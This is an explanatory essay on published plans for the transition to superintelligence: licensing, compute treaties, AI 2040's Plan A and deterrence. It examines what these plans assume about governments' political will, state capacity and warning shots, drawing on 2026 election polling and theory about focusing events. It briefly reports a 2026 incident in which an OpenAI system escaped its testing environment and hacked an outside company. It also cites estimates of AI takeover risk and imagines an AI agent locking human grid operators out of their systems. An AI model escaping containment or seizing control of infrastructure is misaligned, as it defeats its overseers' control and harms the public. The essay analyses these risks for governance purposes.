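# What AI transition plans assume about governments: state capacity, political will and the wake-up event

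## What the plans ask of governments

An AI transition plan is a published proposal for getting the world from today's AI to superintelligence without catastrophe, or for not building superintelligence at all. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are explicitly aiming for it, as Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Researchers, campaigners and former employees of these companies have written many transition plans since 2024, and most depend on a government doing something no government has yet done.

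A few terms recur in all of the plans. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Lawyers disagree about how a statute should define one; the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute as one possible trigger. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of its successor, GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed instead of a total. A data centre running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. A regulator can limit a training run's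 total FLOP, a data centre's FLOP/s, or both.

### Why not leave it to the companies?

Several heads of frontier developers are building a product that they have publicly said could be catastrophic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain this as a collective action problem. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and does little to reduce the danger. They cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him.

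Company promises have the same problem. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points to a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules as they stood in 2025. In it, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or nearly reached, a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. The exception is understandable for a company with competitors, but it means that one less careful rival could weaken the promise.

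Other arguments are about private firms themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that no start-up can keep its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would amount to a weapon of mass destruction.

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise stay out. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) accepts much of this argument. Winter and Bullock think heavy regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap reactors could have prevented. But they note that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and they suspect that people who want to leave AI to the market tacitly assume it will never become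 that powerful. Barnett and Scher predict that once AI matters enough to armies and economies, governments will step in regardless of anyone's theory of regulation, so the hands-off arrangement is unlikely to last.

All of this counts against relying on companies, but it is much weaker evidence that governments would do better, and some of the people making the argument acknowledge this. In the chapter *The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent". He still prefers one because he thinks the alternative is worse.

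### Taking over development

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, released on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024), is the best-known case for a government takeover. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across all cognitive tasks) and, soon after, superintelligence. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

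Aschenbrenner expects the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the government as Boeing or Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. This is "soft" nationalization, in which the state exercises control through contracts, orders or shareholdings without full ownership. He does not expect literal nationalization, with the state owning the laboratories and employing the staff, though he does not rule it out. He calls his main claim descriptive, a forecast of what will happen whether people like it or not. He also calls the government project the only sane option, so it is fair to read him as recommending it too.

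According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has also formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month towards superintelligence. It is presented as an attempt at an accurate forecast, "not a recommendation", so strictly it asks nothing of governments. It matters here because it gives an unusually concrete picture of how a government might get involved, and because it has reached people in power. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. In the story, the White House draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The plan would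 transfer data centres from the trailing companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The scenario has two endings. In the one that goes better for humanity, as TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025) summarizes it, the United States centralizes compute and brings outside overseers into the company.

### Licensing developers

A licensing rule bars developers from training or releasing certain models without a regulator's approval. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, made licensing a central part of its October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*. The plan opens with national laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep those rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. Scientists would wait until after that to work out how to build powerful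 AI that people can control.

ControlAI's domestic proposal for the United States, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would have Congress create an independent agency, with commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Industry fees could fund it. A developer would need a licence to train any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another to build applications on a licensed model. Cloud providers and data centres would need a licence to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This last threshold is low, since a facility running at exactly that speed would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The agency would therefore supervise many sites that could not train a frontier model by themselves in any useful time. The proposal would ban superintelligence outright.

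ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for countries to pass such laws at home before they agree on a treaty, partly to build pressure for one. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) pursues national and international measures at the same time. In its example, the US executive branch asks companies to stop new training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and binding licensing rules follow within about a year. Meanwhile, the executive branch urges other countries to do the same and warns them that it may lift the American pause if they refuse.

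### A worldwide limit on compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since 2000, proposes the strictest limit. Under its draft treaty, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues say the halt must be global because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

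Under that draft, GPT-3 would have needed approval, and GPT-4 would have exceeded the ceiling on training compute by a factor of twenty. Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher, or fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4. The gap is so wide partly because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They chose a low number because they think setting it too high would be the far worse mistake. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same compute each year, so any fixed ceiling becomes less strict over time.

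The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Unlike the earlier scenario, the new one is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its six named authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*. They want the United States and China to run a joint regime that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without it, they think superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in their scenario.

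Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would track the world's AI chips, move almost all of them into data centres that each side can audit, and let companies train new models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. AI would therefore keep getting more capable under Plan A, whereas MIRI's draft lets its members adjust the thresholds but keeps the halt in place until developers can proceed safely. Plan A was chosen over a full stop, called Plan S. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* argues that a treaty for a full stop would probably not survive much more than a decade, and that the time it provides would be better used for safety research on more capable models.

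### Plans that ask for less, or for something else

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states can already sabotage each other's AI projects, through means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat should deter any one state from racing to dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, and also propose measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen each country's economy and military. Governments would have to watch one another very closely, but they would not need to trust one another or sign anything. Barnett and Scher doubt that the arrangement would stay stable if AI projects became harder to see or disrupt.

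Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI but hold off on most regulation for now. Their proposal, "radical optionality", is that governments hire experts, secure access to information and create flexible legal powers, while putting almost no burden on AI companies. "Radical" refers to the budget, since they would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation. They think even a small chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. Writing in April 2026, they saw no realistic chance of a treaty banning frontier development becoming law in the near future, and thought that people who want one should support capacity-building in the meantime.

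Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that most of these plans share. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because firms and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They expect this to hold even if AI research speeds up without limit. They ask governments to work on reducing uncertainty and to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks. They think drastic controls would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

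### Willing, able and in time

To do what a plan needs, a government must be willing, able and quick enough. Willingness, or political will, is the readiness of those in power to adopt a measure and keep accepting its drawbacks. Ability, or state capacity, is the staff, money, knowledge, legal authority and means of enforcement a government needs to carry out its decisions. Being quick enough means that the measure takes effect before the harm it is meant to prevent.

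*Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, a checklist for would-be regulators, separates passing a law from being able to enforce it. It has one entry for a law that bans unlicensed training and another for the capacity to detect, investigate and prosecute unlicensed runs. A country could have the ban in force for years with nobody to enforce it, so a signed law alone doesn't show that a government has this capacity.

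Something close to this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to the American president about the possibility of such a weapon, and the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. As Aschenbrenner tells it, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the committee at first ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, about two years after the committee was set up. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner tells the story to show that governments do wake up in the end, which is true. But he expects Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and the AI project to be under way by 2028 at the latest, and a similar delay would use up nearly all of that time.

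A government that is willing and able to act can still fail. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress's attempt to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

The plans make different assumptions about governments' will and ability to act. Aschenbrenner is sure of the political will but expects governments to act late and clumsily. Scher and colleagues concede that the will does not exist and have drafted a treaty for when it does. In Plan A, Alexander writes, America is wise "by narrative fiat", while China has to behave believably. Winter and Bullock worry most about ability, because recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years. A government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will therefore probably be too late.

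## Political will: whose it is and how plans account for it

The political will to limit AI would have to come from several groups, which may disagree with one another. Voters reward or punish politicians. Legislators have to pass the law, and the head of government has to sign it and keep defending it. Agencies then have to enforce it, while company leaders decide whether to cooperate or fight.

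Support also comes in different kinds. A voter can agree with a measure but rarely think about it. An issue can have low salience, or prominence in people's minds, even when nearly everyone holds the same opinion on it. Fewer people still want a measure when it raises prices, eliminates jobs or helps a rival. A plan that needs ten years of restraint depends on people continuing to support it through several elections despite these drawbacks.

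American gun law shows that a measure can fail even when a large majority of the public supports it. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, the Senate voted on extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. Polls at the time found that roughly nine in ten Americans supported the change. The measure got 54 votes and needed 60. Many opponents of gun control chose candidates on that issue, but far fewer supporters did, so some senators could lose more votes by backing the measure than by opposing it.

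### The people who decide

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, tries to gauge policymakers' will by sorting them into four levels. At Level 0, they know that serious people see a big problem. At Level 1, they believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. At Level 2, they actively push for safety, and at Level 3, they keep pushing when it requires sacrifice or leaves them isolated.

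The essay counts 40 sitting members of the US Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control of AI by mid-2026. Roughly three had reached Level 3. The essay says the larger number grew from "a handful" in early 2023, doubling about every five and a half months. Those figures are inconsistent, because growing from five members to 40 takes three doublings, which over nearly three and a half years is about one every fourteen months. Growth may have sped up recently, but talking publicly about a danger is also the easiest thing a legislator can do about it.

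Presidents and prime ministers depend heavily on the people around them. The essay's author thinks a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views, and therefore wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide, along with their staff and leading journalists. The author estimates, largely from personal experience, that most of these policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The author's organization arranges such conversations, and the author tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

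Agencies can lack the will to enforce a law even after a legislature has passed it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators power over social media companies, but according to the CeSIA essay, they have barely used it. The author fears the same will happen with the EU's AI Act, and that companies could plainly break its rules and face no meaningful penalty.

Political will inside the AI companies shifted somewhat in the summer of 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal publication, that about 1,000 employees had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Neither company had to give anything up to do so, because no government had yet ordered a slowdown.

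### How the plans treat will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, sorts strategies by how much political will is available. Misalignment means that an AI's goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Under Plan D, which is close to today's situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted. Under Plan C, the leading company's management is willing to use its lead over competitors to improve safety. Plan B needs a national government that will protect or lengthen that lead. Plan A needs a strong international agreement, with real enforcement and a slowdown in AI development. Moving from Plan D to Plan A requires convincing increasingly powerful people, from a few employees to a chief executive, then a president, then the leaders of rival states.

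Greenblatt also gave tentative estimates of the risk of AI taking over, which the CeSIA essay reports as about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. Greenblatt has since said that the reduction would be significantly smaller, with a risk nearer 19% under Plan A, which is still less than half the estimate for Plan D.

CeSIA's head concludes that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. The numbers don't establish this, because they estimate the benefit of political will but not the effort needed to create it. The essay's own evidence about that effort is discouraging. In a study it cites by Broockman and Kalla, ten-minute doorstep conversations, which the author considers the gold standard, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The author's answer is repetition, by having several independent people each bring officials the same message.

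MIRI writes for the case in which political will develops, and its leaders hope officials will change their minds as they learn more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's companion website, under the question *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, they say the major obstacle is getting people to understand the threat, and they list statements by politicians from both American parties.

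The list shows that the idea has reached Washington, but it is weaker evidence of political will for a halt. One politician on it notes that experts disagree about whether AGI is a few years or decades away, and wants to understand its effects on the economy. Another mentions "skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, while objecting to a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That legislator was at least partly defending states' rights and may not want a worldwide halt.

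*AI 2040: Plan A* assumes political will, at least on the American side. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Other countries may still try to thwart America. Later, the scenario requires political will again for sweeping domestic reforms. According to Astral Codex Ten, that will comes from AI forecasters so trustworthy that voters and politicians use them to guide decisions. This is a second large assumption, since people would have to accept an AI's advice about how to govern a world full of AI.

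### Can a plan assume a wise government?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy depends on. Friedman adds that winning an election doesn't give a president the administrative apparatus to carry out a policy. An alarmed American president would still face private owners of laboratories and data centres, a Congress that controls the money, courts that hear property claims, and a Senate that must consent to formal treaties.

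Friedman also points out that the terms of the deal affect how much political will there is. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. The terms that might persuade Beijing to negotiate are also the ones most likely to turn Washington against the agreement. If that's right, Plan A can't settle how wise America is before working out the deal, because the deal itself would reduce the president's support at home.

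Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that the politics are difficult and give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which an OpenAI system escaped its testing environment and hacked an outside company. He also lowered his estimate for Plan D, in which the race simply continues, from 30% to 20%.

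Kokotajlo, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defends the plan by saying that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also sees the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a data-centre ban or a retraining programme, voters can ask where it would lead and whether that is at least as good as Plan A.

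A target can also affect what people do with their alarm. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts of the scenario, has argued elsewhere that raising awareness backfires when advocates have no concrete proposals. As the CeSIA essay summarizes his argument, people then put their energy into racing or into founding new laboratories such as OpenAI. Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, adds that a partial or badly executed version would still help and could lead to a better one. His point is probably the strongest in the plan's favour, because it gives the target some value even if America is only moderately wise.

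Mowshowitz's own reply is that politics often looks hopeless until the reasons become compelling. In January 2020 hardly anyone would have predicted months of lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments, and both soon followed. The example shows that governments can do things that looked impossible weeks earlier. But Covid was already killing people when they acted, and the payments gave voters money. Plan A would require ten years of restraint and sacrifice, starting before the worst harm has happened.

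Assuming that America has all the good judgement it needs is reasonable for testing whether a deal would work if governments made it, but less reasonable for choosing between plans. According to Mowshowitz, the paper passed over Plan S, a full shutdown, because it would be unstable and hard to get buy-in for. Under that assumption, the paper can't fairly count American reluctance against Plan S but not against the other plan. The stability objection is stronger because it concerns what rival states would do over time, and both plans have to treat those states' behaviour realistically.

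Kokotajlo told Lawfare that planners should test their ideas as armies do in war games, with someone trying to break the plan. By his account, in a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, an officer playing the American side ambushed the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming. Plan A lacks this kind of test for politics at home, since no one plays the American opposition.

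The failure to explain where American support came from seems to have affected the plan's content. Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, partly because, as Rodriguez and Cox report, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Having to explain American support might have led the authors to domestic regulation sooner. CeSIA's head makes a similar criticism, that the whole A-to-D framework treats will as fixed when people can work to change it.

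Keeping the agreement in force is a further problem. Friedman cites the authors' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A deal made in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Astral Codex Ten cites as a warning the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years before a new American president withdrew.

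### What voters wanted in 2026

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave the first good chance to compare what voters think about AI with how much they care about it. A week later Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described post-election polling in which AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that when respondents were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

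Both results are less clear than they sound. If respondents had to pick one main reason for their vote, most issues would score close to zero, even some that people care about a good deal. The question about a crackdown presupposes that there should be one and covers only its targets, so it can't show how many voters want AI companies left alone, or what voters would give up to have them regulated.

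CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their community. Exit polls have the advantage of reaching people who actually voted. But because these results are only about voters' own communities, someone who would be happy with a data centre two counties away could give the same answer as someone who wants no more data centres anywhere.

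CeSIA's head describes the same gap between opinion and salience. People report growing concern about AI when pollsters ask about it, but few name it unprompted, and most surveys of voters' priorities barely include it as a category. The essay adds that salience is rising fast from this low base. Among people's worries about AI, catastrophe ranks somewhat below more immediate harms.

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres that day, and the side opposing development won 40, as Mills reports. Because these votes had consequences, they are better evidence than a poll would be of what people will do. But they are a poor sample of the country, because a town is most likely to hold such a vote where a project has already angered people. Voters also had to give up little to oppose development. A town that turns down a data centre may lose tax revenue and some jobs, but its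 residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere. The developer can also build elsewhere, in which case the world's supply of compute hardly changes.

ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) projected that Democrats would take control of the Senate, with a gain of seven seats. Crediting AI with that result would be a mistake. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the same event as Buchanan that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. They felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". So the midterms showed that opposing a local data centre is popular, but not that a politician will lose a seat for ignoring AI, which is the kind of threat that usually makes a legislature act.

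### From data centres to superintelligence

One reason to expect this anger to turn into support for limits on superintelligence is that a compute limit restricts large data centres, and many voters already want fewer of them nearby. A legislator could vote for a national ceiling on compute for safety reasons and truthfully tell constituents that it would mean less construction. People worried about superintelligence and people opposed to local data centres could support the same limit for different reasons.

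The worries are also connected. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the Newsweek event Mills covered that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties, on top of an older distrust of technology companies. Voters who have heard the companies describe the dangers may need little persuading that the companies should slow down. Kokotajlo sees strong demand for domestic regulation whatever China does, which would weaken the usual objection that America can't act first.

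However, politicians have easier ways to calm people down. They can make data centres pay for their own power lines, or compensate workers who lose their jobs, and the race to superintelligence would go on as before. Governments have already made a similar substitution. According to the CeSIA essay, child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at the latest G7 summit, and the ministers' declaration did not include loss of control.

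Even organized groups that follow AI policy rarely discuss superintelligence or AI takeover. CeSIA's head searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found the word "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A keyword search misses groups that describe the same danger in other words, but it would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

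Public anger could also grow but lead to policies that work against the plans. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A pointed out that if AI became the top issue in an election, candidates would compete to make bigger promises, and the simplest promise would win. The reader thought that promise would be a government takeover of the AI companies, which the scenario doesn't include. A president who had just seized the companies might well decide to keep building AI.

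For now the case against looks stronger. Voters have shown agreement, and in some towns the will to block a particular building, but the 2026 results offer almost no evidence that they would accept slower growth or more expensive services to prevent superintelligence. A poll that specified such a tradeoff would be more informative than another one on whether AI needs rules. Plan A predicts that AI will be the most important issue in American politics by the 2028 presidential election, which would require it to become far more important to voters in two years.

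## When a warning shot changes policy

Many people expect political will to arrive after a frightening event. In AI policy, a warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger danger from AI credible to people who had doubted it.

By this definition, an event is a warning shot only if it changes minds. An incident is any event in which an AI system does harm or nearly does, and most incidents don't convince anyone of a larger danger. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was certainly an incident. A capability demonstration shows what an AI can do without anything going wrong. For example, if AI-written software let one drone defeat ten others in a mock dogfight, that might alarm a general more than an accident would. A catastrophe is an event that does enormous harm, whatever people conclude from it. Survivors of a pandemic that killed millions might take it as a warning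 of something worse, but a global catastrophe would come too late to serve as a warning.

*Preparing for a warning shot* explains why advocates value these events. Before one happens, advocates have to ask officials to act on a forecast, but governments are much more used to responding to a failure that everyone has seen.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists studied how shocks affect policy long before AI became an issue. In 1984 John Kingdon described American policymaking as three mostly independent streams (summarized in Signé 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to believe the government should address. The policy stream contains proposals, which experts often work out years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream contains elections, interest groups and the public mood. When the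 three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and a large change can pass.

A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. It doesn't supply a workable bill or the majority needed to pass one. Signé describes later work by Herweg and colleagues that divides Kingdon's window into an agenda window and a decision window. In the first, an issue gets attention and somebody produces a proposal. In the second, the proposal's supporters have to overcome vetoes and win enough votes across the parties. After the Newtown shooting, a proposal on background checks reached the decision window but failed there.

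Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event", but he used it loosely, for anything from a plane crash to a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland tightened the definition in 1997. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) report in *During Disaster*, Birkland's focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska is an example of one that led to policy change. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

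Birkland has since become more cautious. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls his original theory "rather mechanistic" and says there is no guarantee an event will change anything. Events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but they don't create new politics by themselves. He also says that people who want a new law try to pass it while the public is alarmed, and their opponents try to delay it until the costs become clear. An AI company that wanted to stop a law after an accident could therefore call for a long inquiry without denying the accident.

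Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, tested similar ideas on Swiss floods and flood laws from 1848 to 2020 to find out which floods had led the country to rethink how it managed them. A flood had to be large, but size was not enough. There also had to be a coalition within flood policy that already favoured change. Attention from the media and parliament afterwards mattered less. The result may not carry over neatly to AI, because people agree on when a flood has happened but may not agree on what counts as a warning shot. Still, it is discouraging for anyone who hopes a disaster can make up for the lack of a coalition.

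DeLeo and colleagues report that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which open more often as experience with a problem accumulates. Signé reports that a 2024 study by Schiff found that public discussion of AI's economic effects on social media influenced Congress, but discussion of its ethics did not. If that pattern holds in a crisis, layoffs might move Congress more easily than an AI that deceives its developers.

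### Eight conditions

In 2026, researchers who favour halting progress towards superintelligence proposed eight conditions that an AI warning shot would have to meet to produce effective action:

- **Likely:** the event could plausibly happen.
- **Timely:** it happens while governments can still prevent the worst.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression on people.
- **Sudden:** it happens fast enough for people to experience it as a moment.
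- **Unexpected:** it surprises people enough that they re-examine what they believe.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- **Backlash:** people turn against further AI development instead of wanting more of it.
- **Response available:** a well-formed policy already exists, with well-placed people arguing for it.

An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it could be hard to attribute to AI. Experts still disagree about where Covid came from, and a virus designed with an AI's help might look no different from a natural one. The AI company's records could contain the evidence, but only if the company had kept them and was willing to share them, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and models. A backlash against AI is also doubtful. Companies have long promised that AI will improve medicine,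 so a pandemic might well lead governments to buy more of it for detecting and treating disease. A severe pandemic could also keep governments too busy to deal with AI, while its development continued much as before.

Military uses of AI do worse on most of the conditions. The American armed forces began developing Maven, a system that uses AI to help find targets, in 2017, and about 80,000 personnel now use it. It has spread gradually and largely in secret, so the public has had no single event to react to. Armed robots are more likely to provoke a strong reaction. Ukrainian forces captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, and film of a robot hunting a person would disturb almost anyone. But Ukraine's general staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, and a public that sees robots taking soldiers' place in danger will probably want more of them. If police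 used such robots against a crowd at home, people might blame the police or the manufacturer and not think about the companies developing frontier AI.

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are a more promising case, because people remember disruption to their daily lives. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline's operator to shut it down, and drivers in the southeastern United States queued for petrol. The attack damaged no equipment, yet Americans remember it far better than the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. AI's role is also easier to identify than in a pandemic. When attackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code clearly indicated AI use. But people have expected cyberattacks for years, and each one makes the next less surprising. Backlash is again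 weak, because AI companies can reply that defenders need AI too, as Anthropic did after attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, in 2025.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* contrasts "fast-burning" crises, such as the September 11 attacks, with "creeping" ones, which build up over a long time and have no clear beginning. Many of AI's effects could be creeping.

The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. They set a high standard, counting only restraints on AI development as success and not better pandemic preparedness. A plan for only outside testing of new models could succeed with much less backlash than a plan for a worldwide halt.

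### A week without electricity

An invented example shows how quickly eight conditions reduce the odds. Suppose an AI agent doing maintenance for a power company locks out the human operators, and eight million people lose electricity for a week in January. The probabilities below are also made up, and each assumes that the event has met all the conditions above it.

| Condition | Chance | Running total | Reason |
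|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (within three years) | 20% | 20% | Power companies are cautious about automation |
| Timely | 80% | 16% | AI might already be too advanced to control |
| Visceral | 95% | 15% | Homes freeze and hospitals run short of fuel |
| Sudden | 95% | 14% | The lights go out at once |
| Unexpected | 70% | 10% | People have heard warnings about the grid for years |
| Attributed to AI | 60% | 6% | The company may blame equipment or foreign hackers |
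| Backlash | 40% | 2.4% | Many people blame the company, or want better AI to guard the grid |
| Response available | 40% | 1% | A bill on grid security is ready, and a bill on frontier AI may not be |

Even if the blackout were certain to happen, it would have only about a 5% chance of leading to limits on AI development. A worse blackout would barely raise that chance, because the event already scores near the maximum for being visceral and sudden. Preparation would raise it more. If advocates had a good bill and enough allies to raise the last figure from 40% to 80%, the overall chance would double.

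Tables like this can also make success look too unlikely. People tend to fill in the later rows with the odds they would give on an ordinary day, but a public angry enough to demand limits on AI would also make legislators work harder to find a policy. With 70% in each of the last two rows, the total would be 3%. There could also be many possible warning shots. Ten of them, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would give almost a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. Real events wouldn't be independent, since the same public and Congress would react to all of them. Repetition might wear people out or give them the accumulated experience that DeLeo and colleagues associate with policy change.

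### The argument from Covid

The best-known case against relying on warning shots is *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares recalls telling fellow advocates in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more transmissible or lethal to study them.

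Soares argues that Covid, which killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, was a huge warning shot about pandemics. Banning the riskiest virus research should then have been easy, he argues, because few scientists do it, governments often pay for it and no large industry depends on it. Yet despite a "valiant effort", advocates achieved "approximately nothing". Soares thinks restraining AI is much harder, because the commercial forces are enormous and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. He concludes that anyone who expects governments to behave sensibly after an AI warning shot has to explain why they would do better than they did after Covid.

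The first premise is shaky. Covid was a warning about pandemics in general, but it was a warning about laboratories only to people who thought it might have come from one. Mainstream scientific opinion still favours a natural origin, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, though several American agencies, including the CIA, have endorsed a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book, that even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. That would be a good reason for a ban, but people who don't believe a laboratory was to blame will feel less pressure to demand it.

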